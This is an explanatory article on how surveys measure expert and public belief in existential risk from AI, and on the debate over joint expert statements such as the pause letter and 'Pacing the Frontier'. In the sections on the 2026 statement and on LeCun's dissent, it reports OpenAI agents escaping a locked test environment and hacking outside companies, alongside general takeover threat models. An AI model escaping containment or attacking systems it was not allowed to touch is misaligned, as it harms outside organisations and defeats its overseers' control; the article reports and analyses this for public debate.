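# Expert and public opinion on existential risk from AI, and whether experts should speak with one voice

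## Who counts as an expert, and what the surveys ask

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Pollsters and academics have asked people about it for roughly a decade, and their results look hard to reconcile. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 and got a median answer of 5% for the chance of such an outcome, meaning that about half the researchers answered 5% or less. (A newer round of the same survey, with answers from December 2024, puts the median at 10%,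 according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.)

Both results can be right, because the pollsters and the academics asked different people different questions. This explains a good part of the apparent conflict. When researchers argue over whether to warn the public together, they are arguing about the rest.

### The events in question

Anyone who asks for the probability of extinction has to define the term. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a tournament in which subject experts and practised forecasters estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers defined extinction as a world population below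 5,000.

Existential risk is wider than extinction. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A future in which billions of people live comfortably under machines they can never again overrule would count.

A catastrophe is a very large disaster short of extinction. The tournament's organisers defined it as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anything in recorded history meets that threshold, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which each killed about 20% of the world's population, took decades. The definition also has no upper limit, so a quick extinction would count as a catastrophe too.

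Suppose a researcher sees a 1% chance that AI quickly kills everyone this century, a 3% chance that people survive but lose control for good without mass death, and a 6% chance that an AI disaster kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years and civilisation then recovers. She should answer 1% to a question about extinction, 4% (1 + 3) to a question about existential risk, and 7% (1 + 6) to the tournament's question about catastrophe. A newspaper could give any of the three as her estimate of the danger from AI without misquoting her.

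Estimates vary with the group surveyed and the outcome in question. In the tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, from all causes and not only AI. The median forecaster with a strong record gave 1% and 9%.

### The people in question

Journalists and campaigners use "expert" for at least four groups, and the grounds for listening to each are different.

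AI researchers are people who have published technical work on AI, whatever they think of its risks. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues, so someone who works on image compression qualifies as readily as someone who studies how to control advanced systems. These researchers know how the systems work and have seen the field speed up firsthand. But Grace and colleagues describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and they may know little about the politics and economics that also affect the outcome.

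Risk specialists are people whose main work is on catastrophic risk from AI. They can claim to know the arguments about that risk, whereas many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). But people who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so the specialists' high estimates partly reflect who enters the field.

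Superforecasters are people researchers have chosen for their record of accurate short-range predictions. They may have no special knowledge of AI, but they are practiced at turning vague evidence into numerical estimates. But their record covers events only a year or two away, and no one has shown that the skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

Mixed panels may include economists, industry staff and policy researchers as well as technical people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 people in 37 countries from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, was enough to qualify. Members of a mixed panel can comment on how firms and governments are likely to behave, a subject on which a machine-learning researcher may have no particular insight.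 But they have no common body of knowledge, and the panel's average answer depends on how many people from each group the organisers include.

The obvious way to choose among the four would be to check who has been right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for experts and superforecasters once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both greatly underestimated AI progress. The experts had given an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%, to four advances that did happen, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts were closer, but only on a handful of questions about test scores. Over all 38 questions, which also covered topics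 such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons, individuals in neither group beat a crude rule that assumes no change.

Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so the best forecasters were not notably more or less alarmed than the other participants.

Having more resolved questions will only partly remove the deeper obstacles. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Forecasters wait decades to learn whether they were right, and nobody knows which near-term events could stand in for the distant one. Extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would be left to check a forecast that came true. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about forecasts of human-level AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario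 Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. They add that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions about risk.

### Concern and probability

People answer an attitude question in words. The Quinnipiac University Poll, for example, offered four levels, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". For a probability question, people give a number for the chance that some defined event will happen.

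Pollsters like attitude questions because almost anyone can answer them, but a question about concern mixes how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. A father who checks the straps on a child's car seat is concerned about a crash, though he doesn't expect one on the way to school. Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved. They acknowledge that their data cannot show whether a researcher who chose "extreme concern" thought the scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

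The verb in the question also matters. Quinnipiac's respondents heard that AI *could* threaten survival. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. The polls differ in date and sample, and YouGov asked about technology in general, so the verb alone cannot explain the whole gap. Still, it is much easier to agree that something could happen than that it will.

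People can also believe the danger is real without making it a priority. In *NEW POLL*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

Ten invented respondents show how far the two kinds of question can drift apart. Each answers both.

| Respondent | Chance that AI ends humanity | How concerned? |
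|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Not at all |
| B | 0.1% | Not so concerned |
| C | 0.9% | Somewhat concerned |
| D | 1% | Somewhat concerned |
| E | 2% | Somewhat concerned |
| F | 2% | Somewhat concerned |
| G | 4% | Not so concerned |
| H | 10% | Very concerned |
| I | 20% | Very concerned |
| J | 50% | Very concerned |

Seven of the ten people are concerned: C, D, E, F, H, I and J. The median estimate is 2%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers in order of size. From the same ten interviews, one newspaper could report that 70% of people fear that AI could end humanity, and another that the typical person thinks there is a 98% chance it will not. C thinks a chance of nearly 1% of losing everything is enough to worry about, while G gives a figure more than four times as high and is not worried. No fixed probability separates the concerned from the unconcerned, so no one can convert the 73%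 in the Quinnipiac poll into a probability, or the researchers' 5% into a level of worry.

### How a figure can mislead

Probability questions have their own problems, starting with which average to report. The ten answers sum to 90, so their mean is 9%. That is more than four times the median, and J alone supplies 50 of the 90 points. If J had answered 10% instead of 50%, the mean would be 5% and the median would still be 2%. The 2023 researchers' answers are skewed in the same way, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Neither average is the single correct one, since the median describes the middle respondent and the mean gives weight to an alarmed minority. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right has good reason to prefer the mean.

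A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk in two formats, one of which included sample odds of very rare events. Estimates in that format were lower by a factor of almost a million. Asking for percentages may push people towards answers between 1 and 99, or the sample odds may have lowered the estimates. It is unclear how far experts are subject to the same effect. Grace and colleagues suspect that technical training reduces it, though even a much reduced effect could be large. They also point out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, which would be odd if careful thought brought everyone down to one in a million.

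Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Suppose that A, B, C and D, who gave the four lowest figures, never open the invitation. The median rises from 2% to 7%, although no one has changed their mind. In 2023, 15% of the researchers with working addresses replied; in the newer round, 10% of those invited did, according to Portfolio. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting worried researchers, then checked the results for bias and found none large enough to matter much. That is reassuring, but the opinions of people who never answered are difficult to establish.

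The effect can be much larger when an audience selects itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% among people who attended a talk at Harvard and were asked nearly the same question as the researchers. Slightly different wording, multiple-choice answers and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the difference from the researchers' 5%, but people who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are not a random sample.

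### Three responses to the same figures

Some researchers want many experts to sign a short, public joint statement. In May 2023, many prominent scientists signed one which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These researchers think the signatories don't need to agree on a probability, because a 2% chance of extinction and a 20% chance both call for action.

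Others deny that experts have any agreement to announce. They argue that estimates of the risk run from zero to near certainty, that nobody has a track record on the question, and that a joint statement would lend the authority of science to guesses. Another group would publish the disagreement itself, in reports that set out who believes what and why. Sarma and colleagues take this view. "Structured disagreement matters more than consensus", they write, and they argue that officials need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

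The three camps differ in their values, but much of their disagreement is about facts. They disagree about whether researchers who put the risk at 5% or 10% would give a similar number if the question were asked in a different format. They also disagree about whether the experts who warn of the risk are a minority because their colleagues have considered the arguments and rejected them, or because most have never looked at them. The case for joint statements also depends on readers changing their minds when many experts sign the same text, rather than dismissing the signatories as a fringe. Those who would publish the disagreement are counting on the public not to conclude that nobody knows anything and the matter can wait.

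## The case for a joint statement

The argument for a joint statement starts from the fact that outsiders can check very little for themselves. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In July 2026 he wrote that the company's own models do more of the work every month, including designing experiments, and that he isn't sure how far this will go. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes his comment among dozens copied from the website of a joint statement. Hardly anyone outside such a company can tell whether he is right, so everyone else has to decide whom to believe. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, thinks experts still owe people a warning. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* (Vincent) quotes him as saying that the public "deserves to know what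 the stakes are".

A researcher who speaks up alone is easy to discount. Listeners can attribute her warning to temperament or a quarrel with her employer, and they can usually find an equally qualified colleague who disagrees. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, gets a hearing anyway. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In a new documentary, he explains that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he feels a duty to use it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian report of a Guardian interview. Most researchers lack his reputation and his independence from an employer.

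Organisers think a shared text helps because it creates common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose six engineers on a team all think their company is moving too fast. Each would say so in a meeting if she expected three of the others to back her, but each assumes the others are content. Nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as confirmation. If all six names are published together on a joint statement, nobody has to go first, and each engineer learns that the others agree with her.

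The Center for AI Safety gives almost exactly this reason in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might "overcome this obstacle". On the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction* expresses hope of moving the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. The preamble to a later statement, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, also gives common knowledge as its aim. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, extends the idea to rival companies and countries. Once people in China, in America and at each laboratory see that the others also want to slow down, he writes, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

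A joint text reduces the personal risk of speaking out but doesn't remove it. On the first day of the 2026 statement, akrolsmir counted 1,134 people who had signed, 267 of them anonymously.

Finally, a legislator who wants to regulate AI can quote one sentence with a list of signatories much more easily than she can summarise forty interviews. On 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development" in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). Five weeks earlier, laboratory employees had published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The shared phrase suggests that the statement's wording had spread, but the lawmakers were also reacting to AI systems that had gone out of control that summer, and they might have written much the same letter without the statement.

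### Four texts

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. They wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the institute he founded.

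Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its 22-word sentence on extinction, pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Hinton, Bengio, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

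In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it, and the institute's website now shows 134,015.

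The fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the AI companies. It appeared on 28 July, and Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement's signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a post of 2 August, Willison (2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,324. They include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

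A fifth text followed in October 2026. It covers a narrower subject and does not mention extinction. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), Hinton, Bengio and several hundred other scientists respond to cases in which AI models broke out of test environments and compromised outside organisations. They want companies to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default, and an international body to set standards and record every containment failure.

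### What milder wording gains and loses

Each text leaves its signatories free to hold opinions that a casual reader might not expect of them.

| Text | What the signatories ask for | What a signatory may still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Extinction is very unlikely, and propaganda and lost jobs are the real dangers |
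| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Careful companies should build advanced AI as fast as they can |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it | Today's AI is harmless, and companies should sell more of it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | American support for developing the means to slow down | Nobody should slow down now, and perhaps nobody will ever need to |

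A statement can be vague about the danger or the remedy. The extinction statement named the worst possible outcome but left open what anyone should do about it. *Pacing the Frontier* made a fairly definite request to one government and did not mention extinction.

The 2026 statement has the mildest wording but far fewer signatories than the call for a prohibition. The totals aren't comparable, though, because any member of the public can sign the Future of Life Institute's letters, while the 2026 organisers wanted employees of leading AI companies. The benefit of milder wording is in who signs. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, which asked nothing in particular of their companies. Hardin's long list of people who want a prohibition includes no head of a leading laboratory.

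thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credits the success of the 2026 statement to three choices by its authors. They asked for preparation rather than action, they wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written of a pause, and they did not spell out the worst outcomes. He doubts that a blunter text could have won the same names. Both OpenAI and Anthropic went on to endorse the statement as companies.

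Wording was probably not the only reason. A week before publication, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said afterwards that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". The chief scientist of Meta AI signed in 2026, whereas no leader at Meta would sign the extinction statement three years earlier, but the incident, the wording and three years of progress could each partly explain the change. More recently, according to 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, OpenAI and Anthropic have argued for new limits on the most powerful systems, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It's hard to say how much of this the employees'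 statement caused.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the joint statement conceded too much to win signatures. In a clause-by-clause reading that thezvi reproduces, he objects first to the opening, which says that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares says experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argues, the authorities would close it immediately, and the engineers would look foolish if they began their joint warning by mentioning better commutes. He also objects to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of models that break out of their test environments, while many signatories have in mind machines that displace humanity altogether.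 thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it as necessary to get the signatures.

Which of them is right depends on what the statement is for. If it is meant to show people in the industry that their colleagues are worried, an ambiguous phrase like "emerging risks" does little harm, because insiders know what it covers. But Hendrycks wanted the public to know the stakes, and someone who reads the phrase and thinks of better computer security hasn't learned what they are.

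Careful wording may not reach the public anyway. The signatories of the October letter write that the security failures show the need for better-behaved models, and that one can "also" see them as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Infobae turned this into an accusation of negligence in its headline, *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026).

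### Can a consistent minority persuade a majority?

On the evening of 28 July, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% respectively), according to a count by Andrew Trask that thezvi reproduces. The figures are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many employees also may not have heard of the statement on its first day. Still, the case for a joint statement assumes that such a small minority can influence others if its members all say the same thing.

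The classic evidence comes from *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969). People in groups of six named aloud the colour of 36 slides, which were all blue and differed only in brightness. Four members of each group were real participants, who had passed a test for colour blindness, and the other two were confederates working for the experimenters. When the confederates called every slide "green", the real participants said "green" in 8.42% of their answers, and roughly a third of them did so at least once. When the confederates said "green" for 24 slides and "blue" for the other 12, the figure fell to 1.25%. In groups with no confederates, it was 0.25%.

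Participants then sorted a series of blue-green discs in private. Those who had heard the consistent minority were more likely than others to call an ambiguous disc green, especially if they had never said "green" aloud. Moscovici concluded that a minority can change what people privately think even when they won't admit it in front of the group.

The replication record is mixed. A follow-up by Moscovici and Personnaz in 1980 appeared to show that a minority could alter even the afterimage people saw when they looked away from a slide. Other psychologists had trouble reproducing this, including Martin, who reported a series of attempted replications in *Majority and Minority Influence Using the Afterimage Paradigm* (1998). The broader finding has held up better. *Minority Influence* (Wood, Lundgren and colleagues, 1994) pooled many experiments and found that minorities were more influential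 when they were consistent. Their influence appeared mainly on private and indirect measures, and much less in public statements or on the exact point at issue.

This is weak support for a public warning about AI. The two confederates were a third of their group, sat in the same room and had no visible motive, and nobody argued with them. The signatories are a much smaller share of their field, some of them run the companies they want governments to restrain, and well-known colleagues contradict them in public. The participants could also look at the slide, whereas newspaper readers can't observe the risk of extinction, so they may rely more on experts or may have no reason to reconsider. Studies of consensus messaging, in which researchers tell people what share of experts agree on a claim, are much closer to the real case.

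If any lesson from the colour experiment applies here, it is that inconsistency reduces influence, since the two confederates lost most of theirs when they said "blue" a third of the time. Bengio has signed texts that call for a pause, for making AI risk a global priority, for a prohibition and for better containment. Readers may see four sensible responses to a single worry, or campaigners who keep changing their demand. The experiment does not help predict which reading will be more common, because the confederates had only one word to repeat.

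### One sentence and many reasons

Critics of joint statements object that people can sign the same sentence for different reasons. The pause letter, for example, asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Anyone troubled by just one of these could sign.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed those of the letter's first hundred signatories who agreed to talk. Few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity's existence. More were worried about how fast companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were competing, and many had signed without expecting a six-month pause to happen. Early signatories who accept an interview may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later, so the interviews can't show what share of all signatories held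 each view. They do show that the letter's 31,810 signatures can't all be counted as predictions that AI will destroy humanity.

The comments on the 2026 statement show the same spread. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls the race to build machines smarter than humans "insane and suicidal", while Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI can imagine wanting an indefinite ban on AI development in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that slowing AI down could do more harm than good if governments handle it badly. He signed because he would rather governments have a plan than improvise in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from comments like these that signing did not mean agreement.

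Carroll and Sawyer disagree about whether a slowdown would be wise, but they agree that someone should work out in advance how to do it, which is all the statement's organisers asked for. This agreement is real, and their different reasons arguably make it more impressive, because the request would still be justified if either man were wrong about the danger.

The objection has more force once an official accepts the request and has to act on it, because the official can't tell from 1,324 signatures which signatories to follow. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and wants binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his own endorsement "conflicted" because he distrusts what governments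 might do with such powerful technology. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants America to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China.

Signatories can disagree about what they have signed. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, says in Hardin's announcement that the Statement on Superintelligence is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In the same announcement Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, says that "experts want to ban it". The signatures show only that some eminent experts want a prohibition. To say what experts in general want, Tegmark would need to know how many others read the text and decided not to sign.

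## The case that there is no agreement to announce

A joint statement lists only the people who agreed to sign it. Hinton and Bengio, who have signed several warnings, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and Meta's former chief AI scientist, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A newspaper reader who sees only the joint statements would not know that the three disagree, so critics accuse the organisers of presenting one camp as the whole field.

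### One incident, several readings

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped and targeted Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI tools, among other targets. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blames the people who built an insecure test environment and thinks better engineering would have prevented the incident.

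Yann LeCun went further in Seoul on 12 October, where he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development, according to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people already have. He expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, so that no machine will suddenly appear with the power to rule everyone. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, he puts the chance of doom well below 1% and lower than the odds of an asteroid strike.

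The two sides agree on some of this. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also said that current systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People who warn of extinction are mostly worried about later systems. LeCun disagrees with them mainly about whether those systems will arrive slowly enough for engineers to find and fix the faults. His account of the July incident doesn't settle this, because nobody asked the agents to hack another company, and many of the worried researchers fear just that kind of machine, one that pursues its assigned goal by means its makers never wanted.

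Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", offer another reading in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They say the AI safety community mostly saw a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents' goals differed from their makers', while cybersecurity specialists mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups have a point but the second is closer to the truth. They don't accept that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather defend against specific dangers, most urgently cyberattacks. They also note that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm.

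The incidents did change their minds about some things. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in controlling them.

This helps the critics, because if experts can't agree on what an incident means after investigators have examined it, they are unlikely to agree about an event that hasn't happened. But LeCun, Kapoor and Narayanan, the security specialists and the safety community all think companies should contain their agents better, so they do have an agreement to announce, though it isn't about extinction. LeCun's dissent also doesn't show how many researchers agree with him.

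### Where a probability could come from

Other critics object mainly to the probability estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor do so in an earlier AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They don't mind academics or companies making forecasts of AI risk, but they argue that governments have to justify their decisions to the people who lose out, such as developers who could no longer release their models openly. They consider three ways to convince a sceptic of a forecast, and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

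Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters have proposed several reference classes for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

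A forecaster can also reason from theory. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to guess from the brain how much computing power a human-level system would need. Even a correct guess would not show whether people could control the system.

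That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate with money at stake. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

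Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record does not make up for the lack of an explanation. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%. If the true chance of extinction is one in a million, G overstates it ten-thousandfold. Yet his scores are only slightly worse than F's, because he is wrong only about the rarest events and the penalty for each is very small. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F scored better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

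Those totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they forecast the same events, their scores would differ only on the rare ones. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. The essay is therefore wrong to call this kind of overestimate "empirically undetectable". But the tournament had only 172 questions, and someone who had forecast a thousand rare events such as floods and coups well might still know nothing about AI.

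Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to choose the high end of her range.

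Whether the chance of extinction is small or very small matters a great deal if a government uses it to calculate expected deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that officials who take the 1% estimate literally will consider extreme measures, such as stopping AI development, on the basis of a guess. But 800,000 expected deaths would also justify considerable effort, so their argument is a stronger case against extreme measures than for ignoring the risk.

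Officials may not multiply the chance of doom by its severity at all. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for numbers about a thousand times lower. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a similar confusion. Inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. People take an aviation engineer's figures seriously because engineers can work out risks from the record of past flights, and they give the 10% the same authority.

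The argument is a stronger objection to surveys than to joint statements. The 22-word statement on extinction contains no number, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it "admirably blunt" for that reason, though they strongly disagree with it.

### What a guess is good for

Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, responds to this sort of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. People have often assumed or claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. She writes that the public would have good reason to feel reassured if this were true, but the surveys show that it is false.

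This reply depends only on the researchers being honest, not on their being accurate. Suppose that half the engineers at a dam put the chance of a collapse at 5% or more. Even if their figures are worthless, the mayor can no longer tell the town that the engineers think the dam is safe. Grace also doubts that researchers write 5% when they mean something minuscule. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave figures well above 5%, and it would be strange if they too meant a tiny number.

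Her other reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. Leaving a technology alone is a bet that the harm will be small, and regulating it is a bet that the harm would otherwise be large. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would often rather have the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. She concedes that the researchers' forecasts are probably not very reliable. She thinks the right response is often to study the problem urgently rather than act on the exact figure.

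The two sides are closer than they sound, since neither wants a government to base laws on an estimate like "5%". They differ over what to do without a reliable number. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they reject limits on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader who commented on AI as Normal Technology's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

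Another reader raised a problem that better forecasters wouldn't solve. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two researchers might both put the risk at 5%, one assuming a huge effort to make AI safe and the other assuming hardly any. They would appear to agree in a survey, even though the first thinks the technology is far more dangerous than the second does.

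### Attention for present harms

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author had criticised large language models. In a reply published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They accused the signatories of ignoring existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse.

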